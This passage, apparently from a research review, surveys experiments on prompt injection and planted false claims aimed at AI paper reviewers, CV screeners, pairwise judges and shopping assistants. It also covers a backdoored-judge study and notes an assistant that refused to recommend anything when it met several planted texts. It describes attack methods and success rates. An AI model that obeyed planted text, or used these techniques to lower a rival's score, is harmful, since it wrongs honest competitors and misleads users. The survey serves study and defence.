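Averaging marks protects less against sabotage when the judges are copies of one model. If one dishonest judge on a panel of n lowers a mark by d points, the panel's average falls by d/n, which is an eighth of d for a panel of eight. If the panel is instead n runs of a single model that all read the same planted instruction, and each run follows it with probability q and then lowers its mark by d, the expected fall in the average is q × d, regardless of n.

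By this measure, a planted instruction does more harm than one dishonest judge in eight only if the model obeys it more than 12.5% of the time. All but one of the models in the web-page trials by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell obeyed far less often, though those trials did not involve scoring rivals. A false claim can work without the model obeying anything. If the model finds the claim credible, it may mark Alder down in every run, just as human judges would if they all believed the same newspaper story.

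The bigger change is that one text can affect many more decisions. A fake hotel review harms one hotel on one site, and the students could mark down only the seven rivals in the room. A single web page about Alder can reach every town whose evaluator fetches it, and towns that use the same model are likely to make the same mistake. Human officials in different towns would differ in what they believed. Towns that share a model will still give it different instructions and bids, so their results may differ.

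This reach also weakens one of the restraints that Mayzlin and colleagues described. Large hotel owners had little reason to fake reviews because each fake helped only one property, while exposure threatened all of an owner's properties. A national road builder that planted one false page about Alder would also risk its whole reputation, but it could benefit in dozens of tenders. The good behaviour of large hotel groups on TripAdvisor is therefore weak evidence that large firms would not try to manipulate AI evaluators.

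## Experiments on AI reviewers of papers, proposals and job applications

In a typical experiment on planted text, a language model reviews a set of documents, the researchers add a short text to each one, and the model reviews them again. The difference between the two reviews shows the text's effect. Most of these experiments use scientific papers, because conferences such as ICLR publish submissions with their human reviews. A few use CVs or pairs of chatbot answers.

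In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers pushed the verdict up, since they had in mind an author or applicant who wants a better result. Two studies of paper review also used planted text to push the verdict down. In a third, the reviewer asked the model for a rejection, and in a fourth, the researchers tampered with the model's training. None of these studies tested what Birch did, which was to plant text in one party's document to lower the score of another's.

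### Room to move

A model's default decisions limit how many of them planted content can change. If an AI reviewer accepts 95 of 100 papers without interference, content meant to get papers rejected can change up to 95 decisions, while content meant to get them accepted can change at most 5. These limits are reversed for an AI screener that shortlists 5 of 100 job applicants.

Now suppose that every planted text changes 60% of the decisions it could change. Among the papers, negative texts cause 57 rejections and positive texts cause 3 acceptances. Among the applicants, positive texts add 57 people to the shortlist and negative texts remove 3. All the texts are equally effective, but the totals alone would suggest that negative texts work well against papers and poorly against applicants.

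It is fairer to divide each change by the room available. If a model accepts b% of documents without planted text, u% after an upward push and d% after a downward one, then

share of upward room used = (u − b) / (100 − b)

share of downward room used = (b − d) / b

### Pushing papers towards rejection

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, randomly sampled 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024. Ten models reviewed them with no planted text, with planted text favouring the paper, and with planted text against it. The table gives the percentage of papers that each model rated "borderline accept" or better. The last column gives the percentage of ratings that were not on the conference's scale, such as a 4.

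| Model | No planted text | Upward push | Downward push | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 | 56 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
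| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 | 56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 | 60 |

Without any interference, six of the ten models accepted at least 85% of the papers, even though they were told that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter. Only 43% of the human reviewers' ratings were that favourable. The models' leniency explains much of why planted content lowered acceptance rates more than it raised them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate started at 94%, so it could rise by only 6 points, to 100%, but could fall by 94, to zero, and it did both.

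GPT-5-mini gives the cleanest comparison because it started at 54%, so it could move about as far up as down. The downward text moved it to 0% and the upward text to 100%. Ministral 8B was the only model that clearly responded more to the downward text after adjusting for how far it could move in each direction. The downward text moved it 53% of the way to 0%, while the upward text moved it 9% of the way to 100%. This result comes from one small model and one text in each direction, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

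Ratings from DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 hardly changed. The ratings had little room to fall, but they had plenty of room to rise and didn't, so the models seem to have largely ignored the planted text. The models also struggled with the review form, and more than half of their ratings were invalid. Keuper speculates that the ability to follow instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate. If so, buyers who choose a model because it fills in forms reliably may also be choosing one that is easier to manipulate.

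The run without planted text used no filler text in its place, so the comparison can't show whether the effect came from what the planted text said or from adding any text. This is a minor concern here, because the same models' judgments moved in opposite directions depending on what the text said.

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, tested only planted text meant to lower a paper's score. They used 484 papers that ICML, another machine-learning conference, had accepted, and one Llama 3 model running on a laptop. The model reviewed each paper without the planted text and then with it in English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic. The average score out of 10 fell by 6.2 points with the English text, 5.2 with the Japanese, 4.2 with the Chinese and only 0.05 with the Arabic. The researchers suggest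 the Arabic text may have had so little effect because models learn to follow instructions less reliably in some languages.

The English text made the decision harsher for 99% of the papers, and 52.5% of all 484 papers went from acceptance to non-acceptance. The study mistakenly describes this figure as a share of only the papers that the model had initially found acceptable. The Japanese and Chinese texts gave almost the same result, 52.3% and 51.9%, although the Chinese one lowered scores much less. Probably the model accepted only slightly more than half of the papers without planted text, and all three texts reversed nearly every acceptance.

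The Arabic text changed 37% of decisions. About 20% of papers got a harsher decision and 17% a more lenient one. Planted text can evidently change a model's decision even when the model does not follow it. Counting every changed decision as a successful attack would therefore overstate how often models follow planted text.

The model read only the first 6,000 characters of each paper and reviewed each version once. The study did not test attempts to raise a paper's evaluation, so it cannot show whether raising or lowering one is easier.

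In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues lowered scores in a different way, through the reviewer's request to the model. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash review 400 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each model reviewed each paper in four conditions. The paper was either clean or contained text in its favour, and the reviewer either made a neutral request or asked the model to recommend rejection and give a low score.

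The reviewer's negative request lowered every model's scores. For clean ICLR papers, GPT-4o mini's average fell from 5.54 to 4.03 out of 10 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 4.48 to 3.10. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average also fell from 4.37, but the study reports the lower figure inconsistently, as 3.82 in one table and 3.17 in another.

The text planted in the paper's favour had a much smaller effect. It raised GPT-4o mini's average for ICLR papers to 5.86 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's to 4.82, but had no significant effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the reviewer asked for a rejection, the text significantly softened only GPT-4o mini's verdict. GPT-4o mini also detected the planted text in one paper and gave that paper a 1.

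The two pushes differed in who made them as well as in direction, so these figures do not show that models are easier to push down than up. The reviewer was the model's user, and models are supposed to do what their users ask, so the reviewer's request was not a prompt injection. A reviewer who competes with the author could use such a request to produce a hostile review quickly, but could also write one by hand, as some participants did in the art exhibition experiment.

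### Whose document carries the text

In both experiments that used planted text to push papers down, the text was in the paper being pushed down. Theocharopoulos and colleagues assume that the paper's own author plants the text, though an author is unlikely to want a rejection. The results show that planted text can make many models mark a paper down, but they don't show that a rival could have planted it. To do the same to Alder, Birch would have had to alter Alder's bid before the town read it.

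The difference is easy to see in the notation for separate scoring. With t for the planted text, the experiments measured

R(x, a + t) − R(x, a)

Here the text t is part of the target's own document, a. In the town's tender, the planted text was in Birch's bid, so the effect to measure is Alder's score when the evaluator reads a and b + t, minus Alder's score when it reads a and b. Text in a client's reference would be part of m, and text on a web page would be part of w.

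These effects could differ a lot in size. When a paper contains an instruction about itself, the target is clear. Birch's instruction has to change how the model judges a different bid, and the model may discount what a bidder writes about a competitor. But irrelevant features sway a model more when it reads candidates side by side, as Tripathi and colleagues found with changes of tone. Nobody has yet measured the effect on Alder, so its size is a guess.

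AI reviewers are lenient by default, but planted text can still make them harsh. In Keuper's tests, five of the ten models rejected every paper when the planted text asked for a negative review.

### Pushing papers towards acceptance

The broadest comparison of models tested only planted text meant to raise a paper's score. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, first without the planted text and then with it. They measured the effect only on papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, because those scores had room to rise. The table gives their results, in percent, for six of the models on the ICLR 2025 papers. The third column is 100 minus the second.

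| Model | Below 8 when clean | 8 or above when clean | Of those below 8, raised to at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5 | 19.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 86.7 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.4 | 88.6 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.7 | 97.3 | 37.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash followed the planted text far more than GPT-4o-mini did on these papers. But it had already scored most of them 8 or higher, so the planted text raised only about 8% of all papers to that level, compared with about 15% for GPT-4o-mini. The figure for Llama 3.3 comes from about eight papers, three of which rose to 8 or higher.

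GPT-5.4 resisted planted content meant to raise its scores well, but its resistance to content meant to lower them remains untested. It gave only 4% of these papers an 8 or more, so at most 4% could drop below 8, even if it followed every planted instruction. A fair test would have to use a lower threshold or compare the scores themselves. Keuper's test of content meant to lower scores doesn't cover GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026, because the newest models in that test date from August 2025.

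Results for the same model also vary widely between studies. Keuper's planted text, meant to raise scores, got GPT-5-mini to accept every paper. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model raised only 7% of its low-scoring ICLR 2025 papers to an 8. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, since Keuper counted a 6 as acceptance, but the planted text and the instructions to the reviewer also differed. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), one text meant to raise scores increased GPT-5-mini's average for 1,441 papers only from 6.86 to 7.21. With another, the model gave 30% of papers a perfect 10, a score it never gave otherwise. A model that resists one planted text may therefore follow another, whether the text is meant to raise scores or lower them.

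Zhu and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini was lenient without interference. Human reviewers gave the papers an average of 5.70. The model gave 5.0 or higher to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. Human reviewers had scored at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters in that range. The model became less lenient when the researchers told it to act as the most critical member of a programme committee. The share of ICLR papers it scored 8 fell from 50% to 7%, and the share it scored 6 rose from 32% to 73%.

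The operator of an AI reviewer can therefore unintentionally change how many papers sabotage could get rejected. Under the strict instructions, only 7% of papers would otherwise be accepted, and so be open to this sabotage, if the cutoff is a score of 8, compared with 80% if the cutoff is 6.

*Beyond Imitation*, an October 2026 study of AI-assisted reviewing, offers another explanation for part of the leniency. The rejected papers it used scored above the borderline for acceptance before the researchers altered them. The study suggests that authors revise their papers substantially during the discussion with reviewers and tend to post publicly only those they consider strong, so the models may have read better papers than the original reviewers did. This does not explain the leniency in Keuper's experiment, which used the papers as first submitted and the first round of human reviews.

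High default scores can also make text planted to raise a score look harmless. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) started with a small test of text that real authors had planted in their papers. GPT-4o reviewed two papers that ICLR had rejected, five times each with and without the planted text. The papers averaged 8.3 and 8.0 out of 10 without the text, and 8.7 and 8.0 with it. The scores had so little room to rise that the test could not have detected much of an effect. Other planted texts, written by the researchers themselves, generally worked on 26 rejected papers.

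Collu and colleagues list three reasons an author might plant text: to get a good review, to stop a reviewer from using a language model, or to prove that the reviewer used one. None of these is aimed at a competitor, and an author who plants text is not necessarily trying to cheat.

Two other studies of AI paper reviewers also consider only whether planted text improves a paper's evaluation. *SafeReview* (2026) reports that planted text raised the average rating across its AI reviewers from 5.72 to 7.33, and by 4.26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) uses a measure of vulnerability that gives most weight to changes from rejection to acceptance. That measure suits a conference worried about accepting bad papers, but it would not give comparable weight to planted text that gets a good paper rejected.

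### CVs and grant proposals

Job applicants usually have more room to move up, because most do not make the shortlist. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank pools of ten invented CVs for an IT support job. They planted either a favourable description or an explicit instruction in one CV, and compared its rank with and without the planted text over 100 rounds.

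When all ten applicants had the same experience, planting either the description or the instruction raised the CV about four places with DeepSeek. With GPT-4o-mini, the description raised it 0.6 places and the instruction 2.4. Because a CV in this pool starts at position 5.5 on average, the maximum average gain is 4.5 places, and the gain with DeepSeek was more than 90% of that.

In another pool, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had only five years. With DeepSeek, the explicit instruction moved a more experienced applicant up by 2.0 places and a less experienced one by 6.5. If the model ranks the more experienced applicants first without the instruction, they start at an average position of 3 and can climb only 2 places, while the others start at 8 and can climb 7. Both groups would then have ended near the top, so the larger gain does not show that the instruction worked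 better for weaker applicants.

These rankings use comparative scoring, so one CV can rise only if others fall. If one of the ten CVs climbs four places, the other nine lose four places between them. If the employer interviews the top three and a CV jumps from eighth to first, the applicant who was third loses an interview. But the planter did not choose that applicant, and neither text singled out a particular rival. Baxi and colleagues say they did not model the effects on the other applicants.

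The advantage from planting text shrank as more applicants did it, because the number of top places is limited. With DeepSeek, it almost vanished once about 80% of the pool planted text. This result does not show whether several texts aimed at the same rival would cancel out or add up.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on AI screening of job applicants, using 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. The model judges each applicant alone as no match, a potential match or a strong match for a job. An attack succeeds only if the applicant gets a better verdict than with the clean profile, so a text that turned a strong match into no match would count as a failure. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

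In the study, an instruction warning the model about planted text cut successful attacks by 10.1% but increased false rejections by 12.5%. Such a warning can therefore harm honest applicants even if nobody targets them.

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, also considers a candidate who wants a better score than their qualifications justify. In a test with 104 synthetic documents, the planted text worked every time on an undefended system and never on a defended one. But the screener was a simulation that followed fixed rules, so these results reflect how Barach wrote the rules and are weak evidence about real language models.

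None of these experiments used grant proposals. Like a paper, a proposal is a long document that an evaluator can score on its own, so the results for papers are a reasonable starting point. But how many decisions planted content could change in each direction depends on how the funder uses the score. In the cybersecurity call where AI removed half of the applications, planted content could have made as many applications wrongly fail the screening as wrongly pass it. If a funder uses a model only to reject the weakest tenth, as Yusuf's suggestion might lead one to do, 90 of 100 proposals could wrongly fail and only 10 could wrongly survive. If the model instead picks the best tenth for funding, these numbers are reversed.

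### Judges that compare two answers

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, which is the simplest kind of comparative scoring. Text planted in one answer can make the other lose, even though the other is unchanged. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) added text to one answer in each pair from a public collection of human-judged comparisons. They used two small open models as judges and counted how often the verdict switched to the answer with the added text.

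The most effective text switched 31% of verdicts with one judge and 32% with the other. Random text of the same length switched 1% to 2%, so the effect came from the text's content. Simple handwritten requests switched about 5%. The most effective method used information about the model's output probabilities, which a bidder in a tender would not normally have. The researchers did not test whether swapping the order of the two answers changed the results.

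The other answer lost each time the verdict switched, so this is the planted-text experiment closest to the case of Alder and Birch. But a verdict that only names a winner doesn't show whether the judge raised its rating of the answer with the text or lowered its rating of the other one. To distinguish self-promotion from sabotage, the experiment would need separate scores for each answer within the comparison, or a third candidate whose rank could serve as a reference.

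*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) assumes an attacker who can change only their own answer, cannot read the competing ones, and wants an inflated score. Birch is in much the same position but has a different aim.

Only Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, made a competitor's low score an explicit goal. They tampered with the models' training instead of planting text for a model to read while judging. The judge was trained to react to a hidden signal, and the chatbot under evaluation was trained to include that signal in every answer. In one condition, the attacker's own chatbot gave the signal and the judge learned to reward it. In the other, a competitor had unknowingly installed a tampered chatbot, and the judge learned to give answers containing the signal the lowest score.

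The judge rated answers to 80 test questions from 1 to 5. When the attacker had full control over the judge's training data, the average for the attacker's own chatbot rose from 1.51 to 4.90 with one kind of signal. The competitor's average fell from 1.44 to 1.04. Because the lowest score is 1, the competitor's average could fall by only 0.44, so the attack achieved about 91% of the largest possible drop. The attack that raised the score achieved 97% of the largest possible increase. Before any tampering, 69% of the competitor's answers already had the lowest score.

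Even here, a signal in the competitor's own answers caused the low score, and the attacker first had to get a tampered chatbot to the competitor. Tong and colleagues describe this as less practical than raising one's own score.

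## Experiments on AI search and shopping assistants

Researchers pushed papers towards rejection by planting text in the papers themselves. Some experiments on search and shopping assistants have instead planted text on one page to change how the assistant treats another.

When a shopper asks an AI assistant which camera to buy, planted text can hurt a rival camera in three ways. In displacement, the text lifts a competitor above the rival, though the answer contains nothing false about the rival. In false description, the answer repeats an untrue statement about the rival. In exclusion by instruction, the assistant follows an instruction in the text to leave the rival out.

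These outcomes can overlap. An instruction to recommend only one camera promotes that camera and excludes all the others without naming any of them. A false claim can also lead an assistant to leave out a camera without any instruction to do so.

Most experiments record only how far the promoted product rises. In the threat model of *SCI-Defense* (2026), for example, the attacker controls only its own listing and succeeds when that listing reaches the top few places, usually out of ten. Some other product must have dropped out of those places, but the success rate doesn't show which one.

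### Two studies from 2024

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues collected manufacturers' web pages for eight competing brands of each of 50 kinds of product. For each kind, a language model read all eight pages and wrote a recommendation covering every product, starting with the best. The researchers then planted text in the page of the product that usually came last and measured how many places it gained.

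| Model | Places gained by the promoted product | Share of the possible gain | Average places lost by each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.1 | 76% | 0.6 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% | 0.4 |

The last column is the gain divided among the seven rivals. Even when a product jumps from last place to first, each rival falls only one place. But if most shoppers buy whatever the assistant names first, the product that used to be first loses most of its sales and the other six lose very little.

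GPT-4 Turbo normally relied heavily on brand and model names and paid little attention to what the pages said about the products. Planted text still moved products five places on average, so a famous name gives a rival only limited protection. Pfrommer and colleagues also point out that readers usually can't tell when a recommendation has been manipulated, because they don't know what the order would otherwise have been.

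Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested products already in public use, including the search assistants Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets and asked the assistants to search them.

One test compared two similar cameras. Copilot always recommended both when neither page contained planted text. After the researchers planted text promoting camera A, Copilot recommended A about 2.5 times as often as B. A's rate could not rise above 100%, so B's must have fallen to 40% or lower. Although the text was meant to promote A, its only measured effect was to make Copilot recommend B less often.

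When the invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, planted text raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. The study gives only one rate for the real cameras, 57.9%, so it is unclear how much they lost.

Nestaas and colleagues included false claims about rivals in a test of plugins, which are outside tools that a model can call, for instance to fetch news. Glowing descriptions of a news plugin did not make models choose it more often, but extreme claims about the plugin or its competitors did. In some cases, planted text raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. They report that this worked without an explicit instruction to select the plugin. However, their published example includes such an instruction alongside false accusations, so the effect of the accusations alone is unclear from it. Users often can't see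 why a model picked a tool, so a provider could lose traffic because of accusations that never appear in an answer.

The researchers also tested whether instructions on an unrelated page could make Copilot cite only one invented newspaper and ignore the others. This succeeded at most 25% of the time, and in 80% of those successes the answer did not mention the page containing the instructions. Text promoting its own page succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. Text aimed at a single news story was about as successful as direct promotion but easier to notice.

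In a test with ordinary web search, the researchers planted text on one of their laboratory's pages to keep assistants away from the laboratory's official website, which was the top search result. Perplexity's default model left the website out of seven of eight answers, and GPT-4o left it out of all eight. Claude 3 Opus left it out of only two of seven, but four of the five answers that cited it falsely warned users not to trust it. Copilot also omitted the website, but it normally does so without the planted text.

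That test closely resembles what Birch did to Alder, because text on one page harmed another page. The same laboratory owned both pages, but the assistants had no reason to treat them differently from competitors' pages.

These results are hard to repeat, because in April 2024 Copilot changed how it read the researchers' pages. Most of the searches also named the researchers' own site, which guaranteed that the assistant would find the planted text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that Nestaas and colleagues did not investigate which sources assistants use or how feasible it is to plant text in them. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that search engines block 98.2% of traditional search spam, but that text written for language models still gets through.

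### The prisoner's dilemma

Nestaas and colleagues also had assistants choose among four products while they varied how many of the four pages contained planted text. Sellers who planted text did better than those who did not, but all sellers did worse as more of them planted it. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several planted texts.

A simplified case with two sellers shows why this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 100 shoppers each buy a camera the assistant recommends, and split evenly when it recommends both. If neither seller plants text, each sells 50. If only A plants text, the assistant recommends A to everyone and B to 40 of the shoppers, roughly as Copilot did, so A sells 80 and B sells 20. If both plant text, assume the assistant refuses to recommend anything to half the shoppers, who buy nothing.

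| | B plants nothing | B plants text |
|---|---|---|
| **A plants nothing** | A sells 50, B sells 50 | A sells 20, B sells 80 |
| **A plants text** | A sells 80, B sells 20 | A sells 25, B sells 25 |

A sells more by planting text, whatever B does. If B plants none, A sells 80 instead of 50, and if B plants text too, A sells 25 instead of 20. The same is true for B. If both plant text, each sells 25 instead of the 50 each would have sold if neither had.

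The refusal rate in this example is invented, and the result depends on it. If the assistant never refused, two sellers who both planted text would sell 50 each and lose only the cost of planting it. If it refused more than 60% of the time, each would sell fewer than 20, so a seller whose competitor had already planted text would do better not to plant any. An assistant that often refuses when it finds several planted texts could therefore discourage a second seller from planting text, but it would not stop the first, who would still sell 80.

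### Newer models

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models chose one skincare product out of ten, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models picked the well-known brand every time. Chu and Hou then added false evidence of quality, such as made-up clinical trials, to the descriptions of one or more invented brands.

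| Invented brands with false evidence | Well-known brand chosen | Average share of each brand with false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The last column follows from the one before it, because the invented brands without false evidence were never chosen in 1,414 trials. When only one brand made false claims, the well-known brand's share fell to 29% with Claude, 16% with GPT-4o-mini and 14% with Gemini. This drop is displacement, since the false claims were about the planter's own product and the well-known brand's description stayed the same.

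Chu and Hou compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma, because the gain from false evidence almost disappears when everybody uses it. Their figures fit that description only partly. The invented brands got no recommendations when they all stayed honest and 0.7% each when they all made false claims, so holding back would have helped them only if the claims cost more to produce than they brought in. An invented brand that stayed honest also lost nothing, because it had no recommendations to lose. The well-known brand, which never made false claims, was the clear loser.

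The products in that test were otherwise identical, so any apparent difference had an unusually large effect. An advantage of less than a tenth of a star in customer rating let an invented brand beat the well-known one half the time. Chu and Hou estimate that the false evidence had the same effect as about 0.17 stars. False evidence would probably matter less in a market where products differ clearly in price and quality.

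They also ran a small test in which a search step selected the products that the model would read. When it selected only five of the ten products, the well-known brand was never among them and got no recommendations, even though nobody had made false claims. A brand may therefore be missing from an assistant's answers without any sabotage.

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) covers recommenders that read web pages, including one based on Claude Sonnet 5. It reports 62 confirmed successes, in which the promoted business came first in a list or was the only top recommendation. In one example with Sonnet 5, the business went from unlisted to first place. The answer repeated an unsupported claim about the business's ranking and, with no sound basis, put it ahead of two named competitors, which lost their places.

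A seller can also change a model's assumptions about rival products without mentioning them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites simulations in which changing one product's price altered the prices the model assumed for competing products.

### False claims on the open web

Companies have run three tests of whether assistants repeat false statements they find online. The tests used only false descriptions, with no instructions to the model.

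In *Negative GEO experiment*, Sissons describes a test by Reboot Online, the agency where he is search director. The agency invented a person called Fred Brazeal and checked that neither Google nor the main AI models had any information about him. It then published profiles on ten established websites, accusing him of manipulative marketing and describing legal action against him. A tracking tool sent 11 models the same questions about him several times a day.

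After several weeks, two of the 11 models had begun citing the websites. Perplexity did so consistently and included the accusations in its descriptions of Brazeal, with cautious phrases such as "is reported as". ChatGPT also cited them, but questioned their credibility and pointed out that no reliable outlet supported the claims. The other nine never mentioned Brazeal or the websites, even after several months. Sissons concludes that negative GEO is possible but hard to do on a large scale.

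The agency sells GEO services, and its conclusion that authoritative press coverage protects a reputation supports a service it advertises on the same page. The agency does not report how often Perplexity repeated the accusations. Brazeal had no reputation to outweigh the claims, whereas an established road builder like Alder would have years of contracts and news coverage for a model to weigh against a false story. But ChatGPT treated the accusations as suspect partly because no recognised outlet had reported them, and false claims might look less odd if they concerned a firm the press already covered. The result of the same test with a real target is therefore hard to predict.

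*GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) describes a 2026 test by the security company Lasso Security. The company's researchers built a gluten-free recipe website that falsely claimed colloidal silver could heal coeliac disease. They ran 5,525 trials with five models, presenting the claim in many ways. With the most effective presentation, Llama-4-Maverick promoted the claim in 98% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 84%. DeepSeek-R1 resisted partially, while Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted consistently.

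These are the highest rates among more than 20 variations, so they overstate what a typical attempt would achieve. In the CloudTweaks interview *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), Lasso researcher Eliya Saban explains that a separate AI model judged whether each answer promoted the claim. According to the interview, four of the five models were susceptible to at least one variation, so either Grok or Claude Haiku must have been among them.

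Every model received the same material, including ten legitimate sources, so they differed only in how they handled it. Some models cited the false page but rejected its claim. Others sometimes repeated the claim without citing the page, which would leave a slandered company with no obvious source to challenge. Saban knew of no confirmed case of this kind of health disinformation, although Microsoft had found companies planting prompts to make assistants recommend them.

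Makosiewicz (2025), who works for Ahrefs, a company that sells software for monitoring brands online, invented a luxury paperweight company for *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. He asked eight AI products 56 questions about it, most of which contained false assumptions, such as that there had been a faulty batch. He then published official answers on the company's website and three false accounts elsewhere that contradicted the website and one another, and asked the same questions again.

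The two ChatGPT models cited the official answers in 84% of their responses and repeated false information in fewer than 7%. Gemini and Perplexity repeated it in 37% to 39%. Gemini's early answers expressed doubt that the company existed, but later ones gave an invented founder and workshop location as facts. Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode also repeated false details. Claude never used the websites and kept answering that the brand did not exist.

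Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* makes three main criticisms of the test. An invented brand has no history or independent coverage, so models had no basis for treating its website as more truthful than the other pages. Of the 56 questions, 49 were leading. The official website mostly withheld details, while the false accounts gave names and numbers that fitted the questions. The article concludes that the test showed which content best answers a question, not whether models prefer lies to truth.

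The first and third criticisms are persuasive. A real company can usually give its address and name its founder, so its own website would compete better with a false account. The criticism of leading questions is weaker, because Makosiewicz asked the same questions in both rounds. The change in Gemini's answers from skeptical to accepting must have had another cause, most likely the new pages. But he added the official answers and the false accounts at the same time, so the test can't show what effect the false accounts would have had alone.

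| Test | Subject of the false claims | Repeated them | Rejected or did not use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot Online | An invented person | Perplexity | ChatGPT questioned them; nine models never mentioned him |
| Lasso Security | A health treatment | Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes DeepSeek-R1 | Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5, nearly always |
| Ahrefs | An invented company | Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, AI Mode, Copilot | ChatGPT, mostly; Claude did not use the pages |

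Grok rejected the health claim but accepted the stories about paperweights. Lasso's false page competed with ten legitimate sources, while no independent source had written about the paperweight company. That fits the idea that a target with an established record is harder to smear, though the two tests may have used different versions of Grok.

A model can avoid repeating a false claim because it rejects the claim or because it never reads it. Claude Haiku had Lasso's false page in its input and rejected the claim, whereas Claude in the Ahrefs test apparently never received the false content. The nine models that did not mention the accusations in the Reboot Online test may not have found them either. If so, they could still repeat the accusations if their search tools began returning those pages.

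All three tests used direct questions about the subject of the false claims. None required an assistant to choose between that subject and a competitor, so the tests don't measure how many recommendations a smeared rival would lose. ChatGPT's cautious answer about Brazeal didn't endorse the accusations, but it might still put off a reader choosing between two consultants.

### Demotion and simulated markets

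Only a few experiments have tried to lower a product's ranking. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) tests both promotion and demotion. Altering item descriptions moved some promoted items from about seventh place to between fourth and fifth, and pushed popular items down. As in the experiments on papers, the attacks changed the target's own text.

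Product reviews are an easier place for a rival to plant instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an assistant that summarises product reviews from an online shop. One of the threats it lists is a review containing instructions that discredit other products. The paper analyses this as a possible attack and does not measure how often it would work.

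*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a simulated market where researchers can test several kinds of planted text to find out which harms rivals most. In it, AI agents buy meals for customers and other agents represent restaurants. The manipulation tactics include fake awards, false scares about nearby restaurants, an instruction to choose one restaurant and an instruction to avoid its competitors. Fake awards can displace a rival, false scares misrepresent rivals, and either instruction can exclude them. A restaurant's revenue alone would not show which of these happened, because a customer scared away from competitors pays the same restaurant as one attracted by a fake award.

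Rivals in this market could also lose business without any manipulation. Most models contacted only a small share of the restaurants they found, however long the list was, and they tended to accept early offers. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently contacted every restaurant it was given. If a false accusation made an agent rule out a restaurant at the start, the restaurant would have no chance to deny it or quote a price.

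*Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) measures a different kind of harm, in which one seller misleads the AI that sets a competitor's prices. Two or three simulated firms each used a language model to set prices for 300 rounds. One firm could alter the market information that a rival's model read, but could not give that model instructions. In tests of 12 models, misleading comments about the market had the largest effect.

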